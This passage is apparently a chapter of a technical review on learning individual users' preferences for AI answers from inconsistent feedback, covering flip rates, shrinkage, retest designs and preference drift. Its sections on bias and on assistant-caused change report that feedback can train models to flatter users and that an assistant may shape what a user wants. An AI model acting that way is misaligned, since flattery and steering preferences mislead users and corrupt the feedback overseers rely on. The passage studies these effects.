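The researchers deliberately selected inconsistent answers, so the 2% doesn't mean that genuine preferences are rare. The sorting also depends on their judgement of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. They thought that nobody could have a real preference about greetings and thanks, so it isn't surprising that they classed all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. PRISM's design may also explain some of these cases. Participants used a slider that hid the numbers, and they saw several answers at once, so the same greeting may have appeared beside better answers on one occasion than on another.

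Still, the distinction is useful because each type calls for a different response. Non-attitudes are like the random choices in the earlier calculation, and a system should ignore them. A constructed preference contains some information about what the person cares about, but the system should be careful about applying it elsewhere. If our user picks a short "You're welcome" over a long one, her choice is probably poor evidence about how she wants her spreadsheet questions answered. If an answer is an artefact, the developer should fix the question.

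Wu interprets the unnoticed swaps as evidence that people construct preferences while they answer. I think the swaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because the participants had read two unfamiliar texts and then saw only one of them. They may have had a reason for their choice and then forgotten which text they chose. Some explanations matched the original choice even though the participant hadn't noticed the swap.

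To identify the types, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks:

- Repeating an item at a later time tests for non-attitudes.
- Rewording an item without changing its meaning tests for constructed preferences.
- Changing the order of the answers tests for careless responding.
- Comparing answers to related questions tests whether the person has a coherent position.

The researchers tried the rewording check on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. They judged that three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. People's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5% for a harmless question about a bank's executives and 24% for a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the two versions of the reactor request 100 and 0.

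None of the four checks can detect a person who consistently interprets a question in her own way. If "helpful" means informative to one person and comforting to another, both can pass every check while answering different questions. This is a serious problem for a pooled model, but much less so for per-user learning, because if our user always takes "helpful" to mean "short", the system should learn that about her.

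Inconsistency can also shift group results in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts rated by the same person. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half changed the majority's verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

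This result needs careful interpretation because the calculation doesn't compare a person's ratings of the same prompt at two different times. A person who gives a mild request 20 and a graphic one 90 will look inconsistent if both belong to the same theme, even if she would give the same ratings next week. Any change in the group of raters also changes some verdicts. In simulated panels of five, using only the consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters by consistency would produce better models.

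Age, education, politics and other personal characteristics also explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A company therefore can't identify inconsistent users from their profiles and has to look at their answers.

### When answers are stable

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons work as intended, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They are most concerned about unfamiliar or value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral. They also accept that someone who picks one answer in 75% of situations has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn from, as long as irrelevant features such as wording or position don't cause the variation. Under the same condition, our user's 73% preference for short answers would also be a weak preference worth learning from.

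Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found much higher consistency than the other studies. Eight people rated pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale for overall similarity, similarity of form and similarity of meaning. Each person saw three of the pairs again in reverse order, after at least 12 other items. Across these 24 repeats, the second rating was identical to the first 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. No repeated rating differed from the first by more than one point.

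This shows that people can judge AI answers consistently, but not that their preferences are equally consistent. The participants judged how alike two answers were, which is a more factual question than which one they would rather receive. They also repeated the ratings in the same round rather than several days later. Finally, a one-point change on a five-point scale may mean little, while any change in a two-way choice reverses it.

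A whole dataset can have high reliability even if each person often contradicts herself, because individual slips cancel out in the group average. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated the group's preferences from each half. Reliability was 0.966 without advertising labels and 0.975 with them. The researchers warn that these figures don't define a ceiling on human performance.

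For per-user learning, a more useful comparison is between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. If everyone had the same preferences and flip rate, the two figures would be equal, because noise would be the only source of disagreement. In the running example, where 30% of users like short answers and the flip rate is 27%, a user agrees with herself 61% of the time and with a randomly chosen user 52% of the time. That nine-point gap comes entirely from differences in taste. (These figures are illustrative.)

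In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time, a gap of 7.5 points. The researchers had hoped to use the two figures to distinguish subjective questions, on which people hold different but stable views, from ambiguous ones, on which they also contradict themselves. But when two experts labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their labels didn't match the pattern of agreement, and the experts often disagreed with each other. The gap is probably more reliable for a whole topic than for a single question. A developer can calculate it from a retest before training any personalised model. A gap near zero would suggest that collecting individual feedback on that topic would add little.

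## Learning from inconsistent answers

A system can learn from a user who sometimes contradicts herself, but it needs more answers from her. Suppose she prefers the short answer in a share *p* of comparisons and slips with probability *f*, the flip rate, whichever answer she prefers. The system then records a short pick with probability

$$q = p(1-f) + (1-p)f = f + (1-2f)\,p$$

It recovers *p* by subtracting *f* from the recorded share of short picks and dividing by 1 − 2*f*. Dividing by a number below one magnifies any sampling error. That error shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so keeping the same precision takes about 1/(1 − 2*f*)² times as many answers. At the 20% flip rate from the three-day retest, that is 1/0.36, or about 2.8 times as many.

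| Flip rate | Answers needed, compared with no noise | Majority of five is right | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 99% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 94% | 97% |
| 27% | 4.7 times | 88% | 91% |
| 40% | 25 times | 68% | 71% |

The last two columns are for a single yes-or-no trait, such as whether she prefers short answers when she asks about work. One answer is enough if the user is perfectly consistent, and five are usually enough at a 20% flip rate. The multiplier matters more for questions of degree, such as how much she cares about length compared with worked examples.

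The number of answers needed rises steeply with the flip rate. Reducing the flip rate from 27% to 20%, perhaps by asking at better moments, would save about 40% of the answers. The true number needed may be lower than the table suggests, because people probably make mistakes most often when the two responses they are comparing are nearly equal, and then a wrong conclusion does little harm.

### One consistency setting or many

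A system can fit the Bradley-Terry consistency parameter, β, separately for each user or use one value for everybody. Fitting it separately is difficult because a careless user's answers can look like those of a user with weak preferences.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, try to tell the two apart with a similar model. Users compare answers from two language models, A and B. A user with attentiveness η, which runs from 0 for coin-tossing to 1 for full attention, picks A's answer with probability

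$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it. Someone who picks A 60% of the time may be fully attentive and like A slightly better (η = 1, μ = 0.6). Or she may always prefer A but pay attention only a fifth of the time (η = 0.2, μ = 1). No number of such picks can distinguish the two.

Cai and Li solve this by assuming that μ is the same for everyone and estimating it beforehand. If A is clearly the stronger model, the users who pick it most often are probably the attentive ones. They simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each and trained a model on the pooled choices of the 80% who seemed most attentive. Its win rate against the untrained model was one to six percentage points higher than that of a model trained on everyone's choices. When A and B were equally good, the filter did not improve the win rate, although removing the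 users who were actually inattentive would have raised it by eight points.

Per-user learning can't rely on that assumption. If the stronger model also writes longer answers, our user will often pick the weaker one and look careless. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) has a similar weakness, because it fits one reward model for everybody and anyone with unusual tastes will seem inconsistent. It estimates each rater's consistency from personal characteristics. Raters who were somewhat familiar with language models appeared more consistent, while fluent English made hardly any difference. Ghafouri and colleagues, who checked people against their own ratings, found almost no link between personal characteristics and consistency.

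A shared consistency value from a group retest is therefore the sensible starting point. If the system also learns how much weight each user gives to features such as length and tone, those weights will account for some of the individual differences in consistency, since an erratic user ends up with small weights on everything. Estimating each user's consistency separately takes many answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) scored the reliability of 227 annotators from 0 to 1. Most scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and the scores below 0.4 came mainly from people who had labelled too few items for a stable estimate.

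### Strong and slight preferences

A system can also give more weight to a user's strong preferences than to slight ones. In the retest, the implied flip rate was 15% when people had called a response much better and 29% when they had called it slightly better. By Bayes' rule, if the flip rate is *f*, a pick multiplies the odds that the user prefers that kind of response by (1 − *f*)/*f*, which is 5.7 for a strong preference and 2.4 for a slight one. One strong pick therefore gives about as much evidence as two slight ones, since 2.4 squared is 5.8.

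Suppose our user calls a long answer slightly better twice and a short answer much better once. A simple count favours long answers by two to one, but the evidence is almost exactly balanced if "much better" gets about twice the weight of "slightly better". Both flip rates are rough estimates, so a weight of two is only a reasonable first guess.

A cruder solution is to discard the slight preferences, but the evidence for it is mixed. Huang and colleagues removed the labels in which annotators had expressed the least confidence and trained a model on the rest. Its win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2% on one benchmark and fell from 39.5% to 38.7% on another. This was pooled training, where labels are plentiful, and there is less reason to discard any when a system has only ten answers from one user.

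### Repeating a question or asking a new one

Repeating questions is the way to measure consistency, but new questions are usually better for learning what a user wants on average. Suppose she prefers short answers on 75% of work topics and has a 20% flip rate. Score each short pick as +1 and each long pick as −1. The variance of her picks (their average squared distance from the mean) is then 0.27 from real differences between topics plus 0.64 from slips. With twelve answers to spend, the variance of the estimated average is

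$$\frac{0.27 + 0.64}{12} = 0.076 \quad\text{for twelve topics,}\qquad \frac{0.27}{6} + \frac{0.64}{12} = 0.098 \quad\text{for six topics asked twice.}$$

Nine or ten new questions would do as well as the six repeated ones. (These figures are illustrative.)

New questions can mislead the system, however, when the strength of a preference varies a lot. Suppose a short answer is worth 0.2 more to her on three quarters of her questions, and a long one is worth 0.8 more on the rest, which are about contracts. If the system had to use one length for every question, long would be slightly better, since 0.25 × 0.8 is more than 0.75 × 0.2. But with β at 5, she picks the short answer 73% of the time on ordinary questions and 2% of the time on contracts, or 55% overall. A system that counts one pick per question will therefore choose short answers, and asking about more topics will increase its confidence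 in that choice.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study this problem for rankings of models across many users and tasks. They prove that repeats can solve it. If an answer wins *W* of *d* repeats of the same comparison, one of their methods estimates the value gap as

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(H_W - H_{d-W}\right), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}, \qquad H_0 = 0$$

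The bias in this estimate shrinks exponentially as *d* grows, so the number of repeats per question has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking must detect. With a more obvious method, which caps each estimate at the largest possible gap, the number of repeats must grow in proportion to 1/Δ².

The number of repeats needed can still be large, even though it grows slowly. In the contract example, the formula favours long answers on average only after about 14 repeats of every question. Few users would answer every question that many times. On the public comparison site LM Arena, 90,000 users had given 240,000 votes by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Less feedback would be needed to learn how strong a preference is if the system asked how much better an answer is, or treated contracts as a separate context.

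### Shrinking an estimate towards the population

When a system has only a few answers from a user, it can improve its estimate of her preference by moving it towards the average for all users, which statisticians call shrinkage. If *ȳ* is the average of her *n* answers and *m* is the average for all users, the estimate is *wȳ* + (1 − *w*)*m*, and the system has to choose the weight *w*.

Her own average is off because of noise, by a squared amount of *V*ₙ/*n* on average, where *V*ₙ is the noise variance of one answer. The population average is off because she differs from other people, by a squared amount of *V*ᵦ on average, where *V*ᵦ is the variance between users. The expected squared error of the combined estimate is

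$$w^2\,\frac{V_n}{n} + (1-w)^2\,V_b$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives *wV*ₙ/*n* = (1 − *w*)*V*ᵦ, and therefore

$$w = \frac{n V_b}{n V_b + V_n}$$

Suppose our user has picked the short answer four times out of five, while people in general pick it 41% of the time. In the running example, where 30% of users prefer short answers and everyone is 73% consistent, users differ a lot. Imagine instead that users' rates of picking the short answer have a standard deviation of only five percentage points around the same 41%. (Both cases are illustrative.)

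| | Users differ much | Users differ little |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between users | 0.045 | 0.0025 |
| Noise variance of one answer | 0.197 | 0.239 |
| Weight on her own five answers | 53% | 5% |
| Estimated chance that she picks a short answer | 62% | 43% |
| Answers needed before her own average gets half the weight | 4 or 5 | 96 |

The same five answers justify giving her short replies only in the population where users differ more. When users differ little, the system would need about 96 answers from her before giving her average as much weight as the population average, and collecting that many would hardly be worthwhile.

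The formula gives the best weighted average, but it doesn't account for how preferences are distributed across users. If users fall into two distinct groups and the system's model includes this, it can calculate a 90% probability that she belongs to the short-answer group. Her estimated chance of picking a short answer is then 68% instead of 62%.

*PEBS* (2026) used shrinkage to convert a reward model's scores into predictions of the ratings given by 1,394 real PRISM users. The typical error was 25.5 points with one conversion for everybody and 23.7 with a separate conversion for each user. Shrinking the separate conversions towards the population's reduced the error further for 77.3% of users. Shrinkage is easy to compute and seems to help most people, but an error of over 20 points on a 100-point scale still leaves a lot about each person unexplained.

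Starting from a shared guess about users can make a system look better informed about a new user than it is. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) tested a Bayesian method that starts this way and produces a range for each new user's preferences. In simulations, ranges designed to contain the truth 90% of the time did so about 89% of the time, after both 10 and 25 comparisons. But ranges based on the shared guess alone were about as wide and contained the truth about as often. A developer should check how much the range narrows once the user's own answers are included.

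### How well noise-tolerant methods work

Most experiments on noisy feedback pool data across users. Oh and colleagues' method instead learns one user's priorities at a time, though they tested it only on simulated users. About 10% of the answers were wrong in a chatbot task and about 20% in a summarising task. The method never treats a profile as impossible, which turned out to be important. In one run, the simulated user's second answer was wrong and moved the estimate away from the true profile, but the estimate began to recover with the third answer. A rule that excluded every profile that conflicted with an answer would have permanently excluded the true one.

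Their method was more accurate than the alternatives at every noise level they tried. With four qualities, it needed up to 40 comparisons for a fairly consistent user and 20 for a perfectly consistent one. When the user made no mistakes, any assumed flip rate from 10% to 30% worked about equally well, which suggests that a rough estimate from retesting a group is good enough. The standard Bradley-Terry update with randomly chosen questions didn't become more accurate with more answers.

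The pooled methods can check one person's answers against other people's, which is impossible with a single user. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has one true preference. Their method alternates between estimating that preference and estimating how often each annotator reports it correctly. It then gives contested comparisons less weight in training. With equally reliable annotators, a 3–2 vote gets an agreement score of 0.03 and a unanimous vote gets 1. A rescaling step gives even an evenly split vote a training weight of one half.

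This method raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 43.7% to 46.6% on one benchmark, but a different model lost about a point on the same benchmark. The larger problem for per-user learning is the assumption that everyone shares one true preference. If four annotators prefer the long answer and our user prefers the short one, the method treats her preference as an error.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, look for labels that conflict with those of similar texts. Their method pairs each labelled answer with the reward model's predictions for answers of similar meaning and ignores a fixed share of the labels, those that fit worst. They flipped some labels in three pooled datasets, trained reward models on them and tested the models on clean labels. The average squared error fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on one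 dataset and from 0.089 to 0.057 on another. The method worked best when the share of labels it kept was close to the share that was correct, so it too needs an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

The method would probably work poorly on one person's answers. Its accuracy improved as it compared more examples at a time, from 64 up to 512, and few users will give that many answers. With a small number of answers, it might also discard the contract question on which our user picked the long answer, even though she does want more detail there.

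### Bias that more answers don't remove

All these methods work best when a user's errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out. If a bias keeps pushing her choices in the same direction, away from what she really wants, more answers make the system more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The effect of length in PRISM-X shows how strong such an influence could be. At the measured rate of 1.57 per 100 characters, an extra 300 characters would multiply the odds that people pick an answer by 3.9. Suppose our user, after working with both kinds of answer, would choose the short one 73% of the time. But when she has to pick at a glance, the longer one looks more thorough, and its odds rise by that factor of 3.9. She then picks the short answer only 41% of the time. The majority of five picks matches her considered preference 34% of the time, and the majority of 101 picks matches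 it 4% of the time. (The example is illustrative.)

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so not all of the length effect is bias. The figure of 1.57 is also an average, and a particular user may not show the effect. To find out, a developer could compare what she picks at a glance with what she says she wants or with how she edits the answers she uses.

More worryingly, feedback can teach a model to flatter users at the same time as it teaches something useful. With length and other traits held constant, Kirk and colleagues found that each additional point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. Since fine-tuning had raised sycophancy by half a point, flattery may have contributed about 1.1 points to the fine-tuned models' ratings. By the same calculation, greater specificity, which is presumably a real improvement, may have contributed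 2.2 points.

Flattery from the model and from the user may also reinforce each other. In the human conversations, a more sycophantic message from either one tended to precede a more sycophantic message from the other. A system that keeps learning from such conversations could become more flattering even if what the user wants does not change.

Position is the easiest bias to deal with. When participants ranked four models side by side, they put the one on the far right first 28.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Showing answers in random order turns this bias into ordinary noise. To deal with length bias, a developer can compare answers of similar length or estimate the effect of length separately, though only the second works when the preference being learned is about length. Flattery is harder to deal with because people don't usually ask for it or notice it. It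 may be safest to exclude it from the traits a system can adapt to each user.

Statistical corrections for noise don't help much with this bias. Shrinkage moves the estimate of a user's preferences towards a population average that contains the same bias. Filters such as the one by Pan and colleagues keep biased labels because those labels agree with each other. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors look systematic.

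### What follow-up messages can teach

Follow-up messages are so much more common than ratings that they can make up for a fair amount of random error. If a system misreads 40% of them at random, about nine carry as much information as one rating with a 20% flip rate (25 divided by 2.8). In Google's programming assistant, messages with a positive or negative tone were about 13 times as common as ratings, so they could still be the richer source. (The two error rates are assumptions.)

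But the errors aren't all random. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied follow-up messages in two large collections of conversations. Some users rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake (with or without correcting it) or asked for missing information. Praise was sometimes misleading because some users praised a model for harmful answers it should have refused. This partly explains why the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Detecting feedback also introduced errors. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, correctly sorted messages into positive, negative and no feedback only 55% of the time.

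Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint provided or from the original request alone, and trained two small models on the results. Using complaints from everyday conversations raised the score of one model, Vicuna-7B, from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10 on a set of short questions. On longer and more detailed requests, which were scored on a different scale, its score fell from 28.0 to 23.4.

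One explanation they offer is that the training taught the models to guess at unspoken wishes, which does harm when a request already specifies what the user wants. But a system that learns one user's preferences needs to discover her unspoken wishes. If our user replies "shorter, please", the system learns something useful about her, even though her reply would be poor training data for a model that serves everyone.

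*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) provides some support for this distinction. The researchers used a language model to judge whether critical feedback from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that the feedback should in only 48% of cases. Much of the rest was personal, as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. The researchers removed this feedback because they wanted to improve a general model, but a system that learns about individuals should keep it.

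Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two models revise the criticised answers with and without the remaining feedback. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model did so in 53% and 26% of cases. But when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. They conclude that earlier tests underestimated how much feedback helps because those tests relied on AI judges.

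That may well be part of the explanation, but their measure of success has problems too. Another AI model judged whether each revision had addressed the feedback, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with human annotators' judgments. The test also covers only the repair of a single answer, and a user who asks for a shorter version of today's email isn't necessarily asking for tomorrow's to be shorter.

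Careful filtering can make follow-up messages much more useful, at least for pooled training. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on 186,000 of them, in four steps:

1. A language model sorted each message into one of five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and chose the neutral level whenever it lacked strong evidence.
2. If a neutral message closely resembled a positive one within two turns in the same conversation, the researchers reclassified it as positive. This added about 12,300 examples.
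3. The language model looked for complaints about refusals that were in fact justified, and the researchers corrected 572 of these.
4. They discarded the messages that were still neutral.

The resulting model did about as well as conventional reward models on several benchmarks, and better on a test designed to catch models that favour style over accuracy. The 572 corrections made up only about 0.3% of the data, but when a smaller version of the model was trained without them, its accuracy fell from 90% to 29% on requests that a model should refuse. Its accuracy on harmless requests rose from 72% to 97%, because it had learned to give refusals low scores in general. Such a small share of random errors would hardly have mattered, but these errors were all biased against refusals.

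Peng and colleagues also found that the same amount of data produced a better reward model when it came from ten times as many users. A system that learns from one user lacks that variety. If she complains whenever an answer is long but says nothing when a short one leaves out something she needed, the system will learn to make its answers too short, however many messages she sends.

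## Measuring how much preferences change

A system that correctly allows for a user's slips can still serve her badly, because her preferences may have changed since she gave her answers. To estimate how common such changes are, a developer can have users repeat the same comparisons after a few days and again after several months. People will agree with their earlier choices less often after the longer gap, and the extra disagreement is an estimate of preference drift.

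### Comparing two retests

Over a few days hardly any preferences reverse, so retest agreement *A* depends only on the flip rate *f*. Over several months it also depends on *d*, the share of preferences that have reversed:

$$2A_{\text{short}} - 1 = (1-2f)^2, \qquad 2A_{\text{long}} - 1 = (1-2f)^2(1-2d)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second removes the flip rate:

$$2A_{\text{long}} - 1 = (2A_{\text{short}} - 1)(1 - 2d)$$

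The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found 68% agreement. As a made-up example, suppose the same people agreed with themselves 60% of the time after six months. Then 1 − 2*d* is 0.20/0.36, or 0.56, so *d*, the share of preferences that reversed, is about 22%. This share is much larger than the eight-point drop in agreement because people's answers are noisy. With that noise, a reversal lowers the chance of the same pick only from 68% to 32%, so it takes 22 reversals in every 100 comparisons to lower agreement by eight points.

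The flip rate doesn't have to be the same for every comparison, because it cancels out as long as weak preferences reverse no more often than strong ones. If weak preferences reverse more often, as seems likely, the estimate mostly describes the strong ones, which matter more to the user.

Two other assumptions are riskier. If people remember some of their picks after three days, both the short-gap agreement and the drift estimate are too high. If short-gap agreement without memory effects were 66% instead of 68%, the estimated share of reversals would be 19%. People may also answer less carefully the second time. If the flip rate rose from 20% to 25% and nobody's preferences changed, long-gap agreement would be 65%, and the formula would wrongly give 8% as the share of preferences that had reversed. A developer can guard against this by running another short retest at the end of the study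 and dividing by the geometric mean of the two short-gap figures. Psychologists use a similar step, called correction for attenuation, to compare tests that measure imperfectly.

The estimate also needs a lot of data. With 75 comparisons at each gap, its margin of error is about 35 percentage points. Reducing it to ten points would take roughly 900 comparisons at each gap, which 180 people could supply by repeating five each. A company can measure the rate of drift, like the flip rate, for a group of users but not for one person.

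### When only the situation has changed

Over long gaps, people's situations change as well as their preferences. Psychologists distinguish traits, which stay with a person, from states, which depend on the moment. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to people's use of language models. *HorizonBench* cites the paper as evidence that in some settings people's behaviour varies more with their state than with their traits.

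Context dependence of this kind can look exactly like drift. Our user may want short answers when she is busy and longer ones when she has time to learn. If the first session falls in a busy week and the second in a quiet one, some of her choices will reverse, though she would make the old choices again in the next busy week. If *c* is the share of her preferences that differ between the two situations, *c* enters the formula the same way *d* does. With three retests, we can distinguish context dependence from drift. The illustrative percentages below assume a 20% flip rate, with 10% of preferences depending on the situation and 22% having reversed over time.

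| Retest | What lowers agreement | Value of 2*A* − 1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days later, same situation | Noise | (1 − 2*f*)² | 68% |
| Days later, different situation | Noise and context | (1 − 2*f*)²(1 − 2*c*) | 64% |
| Months later, same situation | Noise and drift | (1 − 2*f*)²(1 − 2*d*) | 60% |

It is hard to tell which situations count as the same, because a developer can match the topic and the time of day, but the user's deadline or mood may matter more. Asking people why they chose as they did helps, as does repeating the comparisons more than twice. If agreement falls at once and then stays level however long the gap between repeats, the cause is probably context or noise, whereas a continued fall as the gap grows probably means that preferences are drifting.

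### What people say after two weeks, five months and two years

Nobody seems to have run the full design on people's preferences between AI answers. Each available study uses a single time gap and a different measure, and the studies give very different impressions of how much people's preferences change.

PRISM-X reports the most reassuring result on how much preferences change. In 2023, its participants wrote two to five sentences about how they wanted an AI model to behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them these statements about 22 months later, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that the text still reflected their preferences, even though their use of AI had changed a great deal. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and 76.0% used them more often than before.

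Participants could also edit their statements, and 46.8% did. The edits averaged 121 inserted, deleted or replaced characters, about the length of a sentence in a text of only a few sentences, though Kirk and colleagues describe them as small. Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. Adding "keep answers to work questions short" takes 36 characters, while changing "short" to "long" takes four. The researchers therefore had a language model extract the separate wishes from each text and group them by theme. Only the desire for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. However, a theme's share can stay level even when individuals change, if as many people add the wish as drop it.

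The 92% is probably an upper limit on how stable these preferences were. People saw their old statements and only had to agree with them, which is much easier than writing them again from memory. In Wu's experiment, most people didn't notice when a page listed a choice they hadn't made as theirs. The preferences were also general. Someone who asked for clear and honest answers in 2023 will probably still want them, even if she now thinks a clear answer takes three paragraphs instead of one line.

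Choices about particular answers are much less stable. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied computer scientists who used an AI agent that writes research reports. For each question, the system proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets or explaining ideas with analogies, and the computer scientists ticked the ones they wanted. Five months later, 18 of them each chose again for four of their old questions.

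People's later selections matched their original ones with an F1 score of 0.672, where random selection would score about 0.5 and perfect agreement 1. F1 combines the share of predicted selections that were correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted. Here the later selections are treated as predictions of the original ones, and the score averages F1 for the chosen actions and for the rejected ones. GPT-5, given each person's other past selections, scored 0.664 on the same questions, so it predicted the original selections about as well as the person's own later selections did.

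If the researchers ticked about 65% of the actions both times, as they did in the main study, a score of 0.672 corresponds to roughly 70% agreement. That is slightly higher than the 68% from the three-day retest with chatbot answers. The two figures shouldn't be combined in the formula, because the people and tasks were different and both retests have to use the same comparisons. Combining them would wrongly give no drift over five months. Balepur and colleagues had no short-gap retest, so we can't tell from their result how much of the disagreement was noise.

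The reasons people gave suggest that some preferences changed because the person's purpose changed. One researcher first wanted the report to treat a problem in a new way, and five months later wanted solutions instead of insights. Another had asked for definitions because they suited an audience, but no longer wanted them when reading the report alone. These changes are closer to context dependence than to drift. The second researcher would presumably want definitions again the next time the report was for somebody else.

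Individual scores also varied widely, from 0.434, which is no better than chance, to 0.945. Each score is based on only about 32 decisions, so luck explains some of the spread. Still, a system that assumes everyone's preferences change at the same rate will probably discard evidence that still applies to some users and keep outdated evidence about others.

### How often an event changes preferences

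*HorizonBench*, which tests whether language models notice changed preferences, also includes the most detailed record of how real people's preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those for spicy food and competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They then described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the six again.

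The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This happened in 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), and the ratings that moved changed by an average of 3.64 points. The result depends heavily on the cut-off.

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events after which two to five ratings moved |
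|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

The cut-off is also the only protection against ordinary rating noise, since the analysis has no retest after a short gap. The analysis leaves out delayed and cancelled events, which would have made a useful comparison. If ratings moved just as much when the event never took place, the event can't have been the cause. The released data record which events people cancelled or postponed, so other researchers could make this comparison.

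Simple random noise probably explains only part of the 17.5%. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points at random, two or more of the six would do so about 17.5% of the time. That would take random variation of a little over one point in each rating, which isn't implausible for questions people answer quickly, but it would also produce many more two-point moves than people actually made. Noise just large enough to explain all the two-point moves would produce the three-point pattern after only about 4% of events. These rough calculations assume bell-shaped errors. To explain the rest, either some events must have changed several preferences at once, or some participants must have been much more careless than others.

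The result may also not apply to other people, because almost 87% of the 160 participants worked in data annotation or AI training and all but one were under 40. They chose preferences that they expected the event to affect, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share of all preferences that change in two weeks. The preferences were also about food, planning or social life, and the surveys didn't cover whether an event such as a new job changed how long people wanted a chatbot's answers to be.

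The three studies can all be right. A person may keep a broad preference for years but apply it differently depending on the purpose, and an event may change a few related preferences without affecting the rest. The 92% figure supports keeping a general note about our user, such as "values concise writing", much more strongly than it supports assuming that she still wants a three-line reply to every question about work.

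### Changed preferences or changed topics

Surveys are expensive, so developers often look for preference changes in users' behavior instead. *PersonaMem-v3* tracks interests across more than a million social media interactions and classifies 1,554 interests by how they developed. About 77% were reinforced (the user kept returning to the same kind of content), 13% faded, 8% were newly emerging and 1% were short bursts.

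The data are too limited to show that over a fifth of preferences change. They cover only 30 days, which is too short to tell a lasting change from a temporary one. To protect privacy, each "user" combines records from about ten real people with similar interests, so an interest that seems to fade may belong to a person whose records were sampled less often later in the month. The figures describe sustained interests, so they may leave out many brief ones. A change in the feed can also look like a change in the user's preferences, because people can engage only with what the platform shows them.

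*WASP* compares texts by the same person over much longer periods, using a measure of similarity that is 1 for texts the software treats as identical in meaning. Average similarity between Amazon reviews was 0.488 when they were written less than a week apart, 0.460 at one to three months and 0.438 after more than two years. For abstracts of scientific papers, it fell from 0.423 within the same year to 0.357 after more than ten years. The steady decline suggests drift, since noise alone would lower similarity by the same amount at every gap.

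A user's oldest texts predicted her next ones less well than her most recent texts did, but on both datasets they still predicted them better than someone else's texts did. Part of how a person writes therefore seems to stay the same over time.

None of this shows that her preferences changed, because similarity between texts reflects topic as well as style, and the analysis doesn't separate them. A researcher who moves to another field will write about different things, perhaps in exactly the same style. Someone who reviewed kitchen equipment one year and children's books the next may have had a child, but may still look for the same qualities in a product.

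The same confusion can occur when a system learns from comparisons. Suppose our user always wants short answers about spreadsheets and long ones about contracts. In spring 80% of her questions are about spreadsheets, and in autumn 80% are about contracts. If she picks the length she wants 73% of the time, her share of short picks falls from 64% to 36%, although her preferences haven't changed. A system that ignores the topic would treat this as a reversal of her taste.

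Developers can partly account for changes in what a user asks by comparing similar questions, for example by measuring whether her preferred answer length has changed within spreadsheet questions alone. But even these may differ, with a quick formula in spring and a financial model in autumn. A retest avoids this difficulty because the user judges the same two answers to the same question. Behaviour is more useful for showing when a retest might be worthwhile.

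### Change caused by the assistant

An assistant that someone uses every day may also change what she wants. If it always gives her short answers, she may come to find long ones tiresome, and her later feedback will then seem to confirm that the system was right.

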